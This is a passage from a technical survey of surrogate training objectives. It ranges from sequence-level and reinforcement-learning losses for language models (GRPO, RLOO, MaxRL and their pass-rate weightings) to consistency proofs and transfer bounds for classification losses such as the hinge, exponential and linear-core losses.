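The exponent α controls how sharply Q favours the candidates that the model finds most probable. A sentence's probability is a product of many word probabilities, so two reasonable translations can have enormously different probabilities. If these are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, then at α = 1 the first translation gets ten billion times the weight of the second, which makes the comparison useless. At α = 0.005, the value that Shen and colleagues chose, the first gets 1.12 times the weight of the second. In their tests on Chinese–English translation, BLEU fell sharply at α = 0.1 and was also lower at α = 0.0001.

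Differentiating R gives

∇R = α Σ Q(y) (Δ(y) − R) ∇log p(y)

so the average loss of the candidates acts as a baseline. Training makes better-than-average candidates more probable and the others less so. The human translation guarantees at least one good candidate, even if the model would hardly ever have produced it.

These changes also make R a surrogate for the true expected loss, because Q is much flatter than the model's distribution and the set always contains a translation that was not sampled from the model. The loss scores one sentence at a time, whereas BLEU usually pools its counts over a test set. Starting from a model already trained on cross-entropy, Shen and colleagues nevertheless obtained higher BLEU scores than with cross-entropy on all three language pairs they tried.

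*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) gets its baseline from the model itself. For each image, the model samples one caption and generates a second, "greedy" one by taking the most probable word at every step, as it would in use. The greedy caption's reward is the baseline, so a sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy one. The reward was CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. CIDEr was 90.9 with cross-entropy training, 104.9 with MIXER and 106.3 with the self-critical baseline, so most of the improvement came from training on the metric and little from the choice of baseline.

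### Language models and checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers now use the same scheme to train language models on mathematics and programming problems. The model samples several answers to each prompt, and a program checks them. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward on a prompt is the model's pass rate on it.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes two popular ways to turn these rewards into weights, usually called advantages. RLOO takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average over the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, RLOO gives each correct answer a weight of 0.8 and each wrong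 one −0.27, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, both methods give every answer a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the objective. With many samples, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate. Dividing by it multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p). Thrampoulidis and colleagues conclude that GRPO in effect maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, provided the model takes only one update from each batch of samples.

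*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for GRPO and extends it to other methods. Plain REINFORCE maximizes p, and fine-tuning only on correct sampled answers maximizes something close to log p. All these functions increase with p, so a model that solves every prompt every time maximizes all of them. A model that cannot do so has to trade success on some prompts against success on others. The best trade-off depends on which function is maximized, so even training directly on the metric involves choosing a surrogate.

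### Likelihood as a sum of pass@k terms

Cross-entropy maximizes the log-probability of the correct answer, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on checkable answers should do the same. The paper's method, MaxRL, follows from the standard series log(1 − u) = −(u + u²/2 + u³/3 + …). Setting u = 1 − p gives

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent samples all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. The gradient is therefore

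∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary training on expected reward keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard prompts, where a single sample nearly always fails but one of many may succeed. Keeping the first T terms gives an objective that equals expected reward at T = 1 and approaches the full log-likelihood as T grows.

Each of these objectives multiplies the gradient of the pass rate by a weight that depends on p:

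| Objective | Weight | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (pass@1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 10.1 |
| First 16 terms | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶) / p | 1.11 | 14.9 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/p | 1.11 | 100 |
| pass@16 alone | 16(1 − p)¹⁵ | almost 0 | 13.8 |

A change in the learning rate can cancel any common factor, so only the ratio between the columns matters. The hard prompt gets 90 times the weight of the easy one under log-likelihood, 13 times with 16 terms, and 3 times under GRPO. GRPO's weight is also symmetric around a 50 percent success rate, so a prompt the model solves 99 percent of the time gets the same weight as one it solves 1 percent of the time. Training on pass@16 alone gives the easy prompt almost no weight, because at least one of 16 attempts at it almost always succeeds.

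The 1/p weight also keeps the gradient from vanishing on confident mistakes, where the expected reward is nearly flat. In the yes-or-no example, dividing the slope p(1 − p) by p gives the cross-entropy gradient, 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small.

The estimator is simple. REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct answers and divides by the number of samples, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers, K. If only one of 16 answers is correct, REINFORCE gives its gradient a weight of 1/16 and MaxRL gives it a weight of 1. The average gradient over correct answers has an expected value of ∇log p, and at least one correct answer turns up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore

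(1 − (1 − p)^N) ∇log p = ((1 − (1 − p)^N) / p) ∇p

This is exactly the gradient of the objective with N terms. More samples reduce the noise in REINFORCE but leave its objective unchanged, whereas in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log-likelihood. (The version used in practice subtracts a baseline and skips prompts without any correct answer, which leaves N − 1 terms.)

With a realistic number of samples, a hard prompt still gets far less than its full weight (14.9 instead of 100 in the table). *SERA* (2026) treats this as a systematic mismatch and looks for a better way to divide a fixed budget of samples among prompts. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one correct answer ranges from one at a pass rate of 0.9 to about 229 at a pass rate of 0.01.

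### Experiments with MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where exact likelihood training is possible because it is the same as cross-entropy training. The classifier sampled a class for each image and got a reward of 1 if it was right. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed the progress of cross-entropy training. REINFORCE barely improved from its low starting pass rate, even with very many samples. Since the model and data were the same, this is good evidence that the weighting caused REINFORCE's failure.

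In a second experiment, a small network of about 3 million weights learned to find paths through mazes, with a million different mazes for training and 256 for testing. After 9,000 steps, RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. In a third experiment, a language model with 360 million weights trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

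The largest models were Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained base model in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark. The MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same pass@k. The paper's headline claim of up to 20-fold gains in test-time efficiency comes from this comparison.

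That saving depends on a perfect checker that picks out the correct answer from many wrong ones. Such a checker exists for formal proofs, and thorough tests come close for some programs. But someone who asks for one answer to an ordinary question gets only the improvement in pass@1. MaxRL's advantage over GRPO may also vary with the setting. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains models that write their own practice problems, reports no large or consistent difference between MaxRL's normalization and GRPO's in early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

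MaxRL also requires rewards of 0 or 1, which excludes graded scores such as BLEU or a program's running time. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The new method averages the logarithm of that probability instead, so a reward level that the model reaches 1 percent of the time gets 100 times the weight of one it always reaches. In an experiment on making programs faster, models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program. With the new method, taking the best of 1,024 samples gave a 7.7-fold speedup.

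### Which weighting is best

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) shows mathematically that a better approximation to likelihood is not always an improvement, because likelihood is not always the right objective. Its family of objectives uses a weight of p^−γ, where p is the pass rate. Setting γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives log-likelihood, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. At a pass rate of 0.01, a γ of 1.5 gives a weight of 1,000.

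Zheng calculates how much a small update improves a chosen metric. The step has the same length for every γ, since larger weights could otherwise seem better merely because they move the model further. The result depends on the metric and on how easily each prompt's pass rate moves, which Zheng roughly estimates as p(1 − p). Under this estimate, for two prompts with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.01, switching from expected reward to the 16-sample likelihood weights roughly halves the immediate gain in pass@1 but triples the gain in pass@16. The gain in pass@1 falls because expected reward follows the gradient of pass@1, and a short step raises a metric fastest along that metric's own gradient.

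Favouring hard prompts also adds noise, because a single lucky answer can dominate a training step. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, Zheng's estimator multiplies that answer's gradient in the group's update by 1/16 at γ = 0, by 1 at γ = 1 and by 8.5 at γ = 2.

This analysis covers only one small training step and treats prompts as independent, so it doesn't contradict MaxRL's higher pass@1 after long training. Training on hard prompts may help more later, when the model begins to solve them regularly. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that the best weighting changes during training. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using many weightings. Emphasizing hard problems helped early on, while emphasizing problems of medium difficulty worked better later. Their method adjusts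 the weighting automatically, and its pass@1 peaked 20,000 steps earlier than that of the best fixed weighting on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one.

Sometimes no weighting can improve every prompt at once. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a model that chooses among strategies shared by all prompts. Suppose there are three prompts, and strategy A always solves the first two but never the third, while strategy B always solves the third but never the first two. If the model picks each strategy half the time, the average pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@8 is 0.996. Picking A 90 percent of the time raises pass@1 to 0.63 but lowers pass@8 to 0.86, because the third prompt's pass rate falls to 0.1. The paper proves that once strategies have specialized in this way, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the pass rate of some prompt. MaxRL can still beat GRPO on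 both measures, because GRPO does not necessarily reach the best available trade-off.

### The bias of clipped token-level objectives

The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that the current model generated the samples. Developers often make several updates from one batch, so the current model soon differs from the one that generated it. The exact correction multiplies each answer's reward by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. That ratio is a product with one factor per token, so it can become huge. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more probable than before, the whole answer is about 21,000 times more probable.

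GRPO and the older algorithm it builds on, PPO (proximal policy optimization), avoid such numbers by multiplying each token's advantage by only that token's own ratio, which they limit, or clip, to a narrow range around 1. This keeps training stable. But Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that using only the token's own ratio omits the ratios of all later tokens, which makes the objective a biased approximation of the expected reward even before clipping.

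For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this omission overstates the improvement in expected reward by at most 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the number of tokens and D is the largest difference between the old and new distributions over the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. With 1,000 tokens and a D of 0.001, it is about 2, which is twice the range of the reward. The actual error may be much smaller, but for long answers the bound is useful only if the model changes very little between batches.

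Including all the later ratios removes the bias but brings back the huge numbers. Yoon and colleagues therefore include the ratios of only the next few tokens. In a toy problem with seven-token answers, including more ratios brought the objective closer to the true expected reward but also increased the variance of its estimate. On reasoning benchmarks, their method matched or outperformed GRPO.

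## Proofs about classification: when and how fast a lower surrogate loss lowers the error

For every surrogate described so far, we can ask whether lowering it in training must also lower the target, and by how much. Mathematicians have almost completely answered this for two-class classifiers judged by their error rate.

### Consistency, one input at a time

A model's surrogate excess is its excess risk under the surrogate loss, and its excess error is its excess risk under the error rate. A surrogate loss is consistent for the error rate if driving the surrogate excess to zero also drives the excess error to zero for every distribution of inputs and labels. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) instead defines consistency for one distribution at a time. Since nobody knows the true distribution of real data, the useful guarantee must cover every distribution.

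The definition allows the model to be any function, so its score on one input doesn't constrain its score on another. Choosing the best score for each input separately therefore minimizes the expected surrogate loss, so it is enough to analyze a single input with a fixed label probability.

Suppose that a share p of all messages with a certain wording is spam. If the filter gives them the score s, the margin is s for the spam and −s for the genuine messages. With φ for the surrogate loss as a function of the margin, the expected loss is

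C(s) = p φ(s) + (1 − p) φ(−s)

If p is 0.7, a positive score leads to 30 percent errors and a negative one to 70 percent, so the wrong sign gives an excess error of 0.4. In general, the excess is |2p − 1|. The surrogate is consistent exactly when, for every p other than ½, the lowest value of C among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest value overall. The hinge loss meets this condition at p = 0.7. Between −1 and 1, C(s) is 1 − 0.4s, which falls to 0.6 at s = 1 and rises after that, while C is at least 1 for every score at or below zero.

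### The slope at zero

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that a convex margin loss is consistent for the error rate if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative.

One direction of the proof follows from the slope of C at zero, which is (2p − 1) φ′(0). If p is above ½ and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Because C is convex, it never drops below its tangent at zero, which rises as the score decreases. Every negative score therefore has a higher expected loss than a score of zero, and the best score is positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers p below ½.

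The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet the condition. The hinge loss has a kink, but at a margin of 1, where it does no harm. A kink at zero is different. Bartlett and colleagues give this example:

- φ(m) = exp(−2m) for m ≤ 0
- φ(m) = exp(−m) for m > 0

The function is convex, always decreasing and never below the zero-one loss, and it penalizes mistakes steeply, but its slope at zero is −2 from the left and −1 from the right. Suppose a group of messages is 60 percent spam. Raising the group's score from zero to a tiny ε lowers the spam's contribution to the expected loss by 0.6ε and raises that of the genuine messages by 0.4 × 2ε = 0.8ε. Lowering the score to −ε raises the spam's contribution by 1.2ε and lowers that of the genuine messages by only 0.4ε. Either change raises the expected loss, so the best score is exactly zero.

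The same is true for every p from 1/3 to 2/3. A decision rule has to assign some class to a score of zero, so it assigns the same class to a group of messages that is 60 percent spam and a group that is 40 percent spam. The filter then misclassifies 60 percent of one group when it could have misclassified 40 percent, and no amount of data corrects this.

### From surrogate excess to excess error

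Consistency describes only the limit. Bartlett and colleagues also calculated how much excess error a given surrogate excess allows. Each loss has a transfer function ψ such that, for every distribution and every model,

ψ(excess error) ≤ surrogate excess

Take an input on which a mistake costs an excess error of θ, so that p = (1 + θ)/2. For a convex consistent loss, the cheapest way to get this input wrong is a score at zero or barely on the wrong side of it, which costs φ(0). The transfer function is the difference between that and the lowest possible loss:

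ψ(θ) = φ(0) − min C(s)

For the exponential loss, exp(−m), which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimizes, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The expected loss is C(s) = p exp(−s) + (1 − p) exp(s). Its slope is zero where exp(2s) = p / (1 − p), so the best score is ½ log(p / (1 − p)).
2. At that score, C equals 2√(p(1 − p)). Substituting p = (1 + θ)/2 turns this into √(1 − θ²).
3. Since φ(0) = 1, the transfer function is ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

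For the hinge loss, the lowest value of C is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 1 − θ. The transfer function is ψ(θ) = θ.

The bound extends from one input to a whole population because ψ is convex, and a convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, since for every θ some distribution and model come arbitrarily close to equality.

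| Surrogate excess | Largest excess error, exponential loss | Largest excess error, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.199 | 0.02 |
| 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

For small θ, 1 − √(1 − θ²) is close to θ²/2, so the largest excess error is roughly the square root of twice the surrogate excess. Reducing the surrogate excess a hundredfold therefore reduces the bound only tenfold. The logistic loss gives nearly the same bound as the exponential loss. Multiplying a loss by a constant changes the bound's constant factor but does not remove the square root.

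The figure of 0.199 describes an extreme case in which every message is about 60 percent likely to be spam and the filter scores all of them just below zero. The exponential loss is then 1, close to the minimum of 0.98, but the filter misclassifies 60 percent of messages instead of 40. The bound is much tighter when the labels are clearer. If every message is either 95 or 5 percent likely to be spam, each misclassified one adds at least 0.56 to the exponential loss, so a surrogate excess of 0.02 allows an excess error of at most 0.032. Bartlett and colleagues proved more generally that the bound on excess error tightens as inputs with p close to ½ become rarer, and that it is linear in the surrogate excess if no input has p within some fixed distance of ½.

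### Why smooth losses seemed tied to the square root

The square root comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. When p is slightly above ½, C has a small downward slope at zero, θ|φ′(0)|, and a curvature of φ″(0). A parabola with that slope and curvature falls by only

θ² φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0))

before it turns upwards, so the penalty for a wrong sign shrinks with the square of θ. The hinge loss has no curvature between −1 and 1. Its C keeps falling at the rate θ until the score reaches 1, for a total drop of θ.

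Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, proved that this contrast extends to any problem with finitely many labels and predictions. Every polyhedral loss (a convex loss made of finitely many flat pieces) that is consistent has a linear transfer. For a smooth loss that is locally strongly convex (roughly, curved everywhere), the transfer is never better than a square root. The Lovász hinge is polyhedral, so it also has a linear transfer, but only for the target loss it is consistent with, which is not the Jaccard loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, showed that for two-class margin losses the rate is exactly a square root whenever the loss is convex and has a continuous second derivative, a non-zero slope at zero, and positive curvature at zero. They proved a similar result for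 cross-entropy with many classes.

Smoothness speeds up training. On a convex problem, T steps of gradient descent bring a smooth loss to within about 1/T of its minimum, but the guarantee for the hinge loss is only 1/√T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps leave a gap of 0.0001 for the smooth loss and 0.01 for the hinge. The square-root transfer then turns 0.0001 back into 0.01, which cancels the advantage. Frongillo and Waggoner describe the same cancellation for learning from n examples, where smooth losses typically reach a surrogate excess of order 1/n and polyhedral ones 1/√n. Most smooth losses in use have positive curvature at zero. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) report a common belief that no convex loss could combine smoothness with a linear transfer.

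### Linear-core losses

The curvature argument does not cover every smooth loss, because a loss can be smooth everywhere and still be straight around zero. Bartlett and colleagues had already listed one such loss in 2006, from a method called distance-weighted discrimination. It is a straight line up to some positive margin γ and proportional to 1/m beyond it. Its slope has no jumps, and its transfer function is at least θ/γ.

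Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, turn this shape into a general recipe. They draw a line of slope −1 between margins of −1 and 1, then attach a smooth convex tail at each end, scaled so that the slopes match at the joins. With exponential tails the loss is

- 2 − m for −1 ≤ m ≤ 1
- exp(1 − m) for m > 1
- 2 + exp(−1 − m) for m < −1

To prove the linear bound, note that moving the score from 0 to 1 changes C by −p + (1 − p) = −θ. The minimum of C is therefore at least θ below C(0), so ψ(θ) ≥ θ. For the exponential tails, the exact transfer function is θ + 1 − √(1 − θ²). A surrogate excess of 0.02 then allows an excess error of at most 0.0198, slightly less than with the hinge loss. A one-sided version is linear for all negative margins and curves only above 1, much like distance-weighted discrimination.

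The straight part has to be reasonably wide, because if it runs from −τ to τ, the guarantee is only ψ(θ) ≥ τθ. With exponential tails and a τ of 0.001, a surrogate excess of 0.02 allows an excess error of 0.198, almost as much as with the plain exponential loss. Mohri and Zhong calculated the curves for widths down to 0.00001 and also found that the bound returns to a square root as the straight part narrows.

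### Convolutional Fenchel–Young losses

Cao and colleagues derive a similar shape by a different method, which covers any target loss with finitely many predictions and labels. They start from Fenchel–Young losses, a family in which a convex function Ω of the class probabilities determines the loss. If Ω is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the loss is cross-entropy. Strong curvature in Ω makes the loss smooth, and a kink in Ω produces a straight stretch in the loss.

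Cao and colleagues therefore add to Ω the negative of the lowest expected target loss at each set of probabilities, which creates a kink wherever the best prediction changes. For the error rate with two classes, the added function is −min(p, 1 − p), which has its kink at p = ½. The sum keeps the curvature of Ω, so the loss stays smooth, and the kink makes the loss linear around zero. With Shannon's entropy and two classes, the loss is half of the linear-core loss with logistic tails.

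In general, calculating the surrogate loss involves finding the best weights over the N possible predictions. The weights add up to 1, and the decision rule picks the prediction with the largest weight. Cao and colleagues show that the surrogate excess equals a nonnegative term plus the weighted average of the predictions' excess target losses. The largest weight is at least 1/N, so the chosen prediction's excess target loss is at most N times the surrogate excess.

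That factor can make the bound useless. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 combinations, which makes the factor 1,024. When the target is the number of wrong labels, a more careful choice of weights reduces it to 11. Drawing the prediction at random according to the weights reduces it to 1, but the bound then applies to the average over draws. Finding the weights adds work to each training step. With K ordinary classes, it requires little more than sorting K scores, and the prediction is, as usual, the class with the highest score. For other targets, each gradient may require solving a separate optimization problem.

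Frongillo and Waggoner's lower bound still limits both constructions. A smooth loss with a linear transfer cannot also be strongly convex, so it loses the faster optimization that strong convexity can bring.

### Tests of linear-core losses

Mohri and Zhong tested the linear-core loss by training a ResNet-18 classifier for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels. They concentrated the wrong labels on ambiguous images, where human annotators might also make mistakes.

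| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, linear-core loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20 | 84.24 |
| 30% | 77.83 | 80.52 |
| 40% | 72.88 | 75.49 |
| 60% | 37.50 | 39.86 |

At 30 percent noise, the linear-core loss also beat generalized cross-entropy by 2.6 points, even though generalized cross-entropy is designed for noisy labels and its setting was tuned for each noise level. The paper does not report how much the results varied between runs, but the gain is positive at every noise level.

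However, the experiment provides little evidence about the transfer rate. Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain to the constant gradient at margins below 1, which stops the model from adjusting its boundary to fit individual mislabelled images. A hinge loss has the same constant gradient, but the comparison did not include one. The linear-core loss also adds up separate comparisons between the correct class and each other class, whereas cross-entropy handles all the classes in one formula, so the two losses differ in more than their shape near zero.

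The other tests measure speed in sequence tagging, where a model labels each word of a sentence. Training a structured support vector machine, the usual extension of the hinge loss to sequences, requires finding the worst-violating sequence at every step, and the time this takes grows with the square of the number of possible labels. The linear-core loss for sequences is a sum over pairs of sequences, so a random sample of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. On synthetic data with 400 labels, sampling made each training batch 23 times faster. On real English sentences with a tag set artificially enlarged to 4,000, the linear-core model reached 83 percent accuracy in 4.5 seconds, compared with 78.4 percent for a conditional random field, a standard model that sums over all possible tag sequences. The speedup comes from sampling, which would also work with other losses that are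 sums over pairs.

### Finite data, imperfect training and other metrics

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained classifier: the limited sample, the limited set of functions and the surrogate. The consistency theorem and the transfer function concern only the error due to the surrogate. They bound the error due to the limited sample separately, under further assumptions about the loss and the set of functions. As Zhong points out, consistency alone gives no guarantee about an approximate minimizer learned from a finite sample. A transfer function does apply to such a model, however it was trained, but only if one knows the model's surrogate excess over the whole population. That excess depends on the lowest achievable surrogate risk, which is unknown for real data. For example, a filter with an average exponential loss of 0.50 on new messages has a surrogate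 excess of 0.02 if the best possible loss is 0.48, but 0.30 if it is 0.20. The guarantees need additional terms when the set of functions is also limited.

A linear transfer also cannot reduce the amount of data the hardest problems require. Finding out whether a kind of message is spam 51 or 49 percent of the time takes thousands of examples with any loss. Bartlett and colleagues note that excess error should generally fall no faster than 1/√n unless few inputs have label probabilities near ½, in which case the transfer of ordinary smooth losses also improves. Faster optimization is a more certain benefit of a smooth loss with a linear transfer, but the 1/T guarantee behind it assumes that the loss is convex in the model's weights, which is not true for neural networks.

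The theorems hold for the error rate, and a different metric can reverse the ranking of the losses. Suppose that blocking a genuine message is nine times as bad as letting spam through. The best filter then blocks only messages whose probability p of being spam is above 90 percent. With the hinge loss, the best score is 1 for every p between ½ and 1, so messages that are 60 percent and 95 percent likely to be spam get the same score, and no decision rule based on that score can separate them. With the exponential loss, the best score is ½ log(p / (1 − p)), so raising the threshold from 0 to about 1.10 gives the best filter. The exponential loss preserves information that the hinge loss discards, but its transfer to the error rate is slower. Convolutional Fenchel–Young losses avoid this trade-off. Cao and colleagues prove that the class probabilities can also be recovered from the optimum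 of these losses.

For some targets, the problem cannot be reduced to a single input. Adversarial error counts a prediction as wrong if a small change to the input, such as faint noise added to a photograph, would make it wrong. The loss at one input depends on the scores at all its neighbours, so one can no longer choose each score separately. The natural surrogate applies a convex margin loss to the worst input in the neighbourhood, but Zhong proves that for most model classes in use, no such surrogate has a useful bound.

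## Proofs about limited model classes, from linear models to language models

The consistency proofs assume that a model's score for one input can change without affecting its scores for others. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, so changing a weight to improve the score on one example also changes the scores on others. Training then has to favor some examples over others, and minimizing a surrogate loss may favor different examples than minimizing the error rate would.

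### How distant points flip a linear classifier

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) describes an example with a single feature x. Suppose 90 percent of the points lie near zero, half at x = 0.05 with label +1 and half at x = −0.05 with label −1. The other 10 percent lie farther out with the opposite pattern, half at x = −1 with label +1 and half at x = 1 with label −1. The classifier multiplies x by a weight w and takes the sign. Any positive w misclassifies only the distant 10 percent, and any negative w misclassifies the near 90 percent.

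| Weight w | Hinge loss of a near point | Hinge loss of a distant point | Average hinge loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 21 | 2.10 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.06 | 10% |
| −1 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.945 | 90% |

The average hinge loss is lowest at w = −1, where the classifier gets 90 percent of the examples wrong. Adding a constant to the score does not lower the loss further.

The distant points determine the sign of w because changing w affects their margins more. Raising w slightly from zero raises the margin of each near point by 0.05 times the change and lowers the margin of each distant point by the full change. The weighted effect is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the near points and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the distant ones. At w = 0 every example has a margin of zero, so the loss has the same slope for all of them, and any convex loss with a negative slope at zero falls as w becomes negative.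 The same slope condition makes a loss consistent over all functions, so the logistic and exponential losses fail here too. A model that could assign a separate score to each of the four positions would make no mistakes with any of these losses.

If the near points move closer to zero, even fewer distant points can flip the classifier. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that, for any convex loss, the linear classifier with the lowest loss can be wrong almost every time even when the best linear classifier has an error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

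### How much error a convex loss can cost

A useful guarantee requires a stronger assumption. Suppose that all scores lie between −B and B, and that some classifier has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the examples. Its hinge loss is zero on those examples and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The classifier with the lowest average hinge loss also meets this bound. Its error rate cannot exceed its average hinge loss, so its error rate is at most (B + 1)ν too.

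In the example, the classifier with w = 20 has a margin of 1 on all the near points, so B is 20 and ν is 0.1. The bound is 2.1, which guarantees nothing. If only 1 percent of the points were distant, the bound would guarantee an error rate of at most 21 percent.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half of the hinge loss's bound, as long as that half is below 50 percent. The hinge loss's guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible for a convex loss. Losses that grow faster for badly misclassified points do much worse when B is large, because they give distant points more influence. At a margin of −5, for example, the hinge loss is 6 and the exponential loss is 148. With B = 1,000 and one exception in 100,000 examples, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 1.0 percent, while the worst-case error rate is at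 least 7.8 percent with the squared hinge loss and 12.5 percent with the exponential loss. The logistic loss, like the hinge loss, grows linearly for large mistakes, and the lower bound on its worst-case error rate also grows only in proportion to B.

The upper bound for the hinge loss holds for any model class, linear or not, whose scores stay in the given range, provided that training finds the lowest loss. But the bound is a multiple of the best model's error rather than that error plus a small excess, so even unlimited data does not remove the difference between the two.

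### Random label noise

Random label errors can do the same damage as distant points with systematically wrong labels, a case that may seem contrived. Long and Servedio (2009) proved this in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. People had noticed that AdaBoost often performs poorly on noisy data and usually blamed its exponential loss for putting too much weight on mislabelled examples. Several later algorithms used milder losses to fix this.

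The proof uses four examples with two features each, all with the label +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature gets all four right. Now suppose that each label flips with a probability of 10 percent and γ is 0.01. The logistic loss is lowest when the weights on the two features are about 2.3 and 18.8, which gives these scores:

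| Example | Copies | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.32 | Right |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | −0.16 | Wrong |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.96 | Right |

The classifier gets half of the original examples wrong. The first weight would have to be larger than the second to classify the two copies at (0.01, −0.01) correctly. But the first weight is also the score of the example at (1, 0), and raising it far above 2.3 would increase the loss because 10 percent of that example's labels are now −1. Lowering the second weight instead would shrink the score at (0.01, 0.05). The lowest average loss for a line that classifies all four correctly is about 0.588, compared with 0.568 for the line that gets two wrong.

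Long and Servedio proved that such a data set exists for every noise rate between 0 and 50 percent and every convex loss that is smooth, never increases with the margin, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero for large margins. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights does not help. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, because it has a kink, but Ben-David and colleagues' example does.

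One convex loss, the "unhinged" loss 1 − m, is immune to this noise. It has no lower bound, so it keeps falling as the margin m grows past 1. If the weights have a fixed maximum length, random label flips do not change which linear classifier minimizes it. However, Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, found a data set that a line separates perfectly, yet this classifier misclassifies half the examples even without noise. Increasing the margin by a given amount lowers the loss equally on every example, including those already classified correctly, so a few examples with large features can outweigh the rest.

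Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model class causes the failure in the 2009 theorem, which many later papers treated as evidence against convex losses. Their boosting algorithm can train decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear classifiers on the same convex losses. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails with linear classifiers but learns the best possible predictor with the other classes at any noise level. Long and Servedio had given a compatible explanation in their original paper. In the example above, a model that could set each score separately would give every example a score of log 9, about 2.2, and get all of them right.

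### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

These examples show that a guarantee has to take the model class into account. The theory calls the class a hypothesis set, H, and a guarantee for it an H-consistency bound. Let R(h) be the expected target loss of a model h, and R\*(H) the lowest value any model in the class can reach. With a subscript Φ for the surrogate, the bound has the form

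R(h) − R\*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_Φ(h) − R_Φ\*(H) + M_Φ(H))

Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. It converts surrogate excess into target excess, whereas the transfer function does the reverse. Both excesses are now measured from the best model in the class instead of the best possible function.

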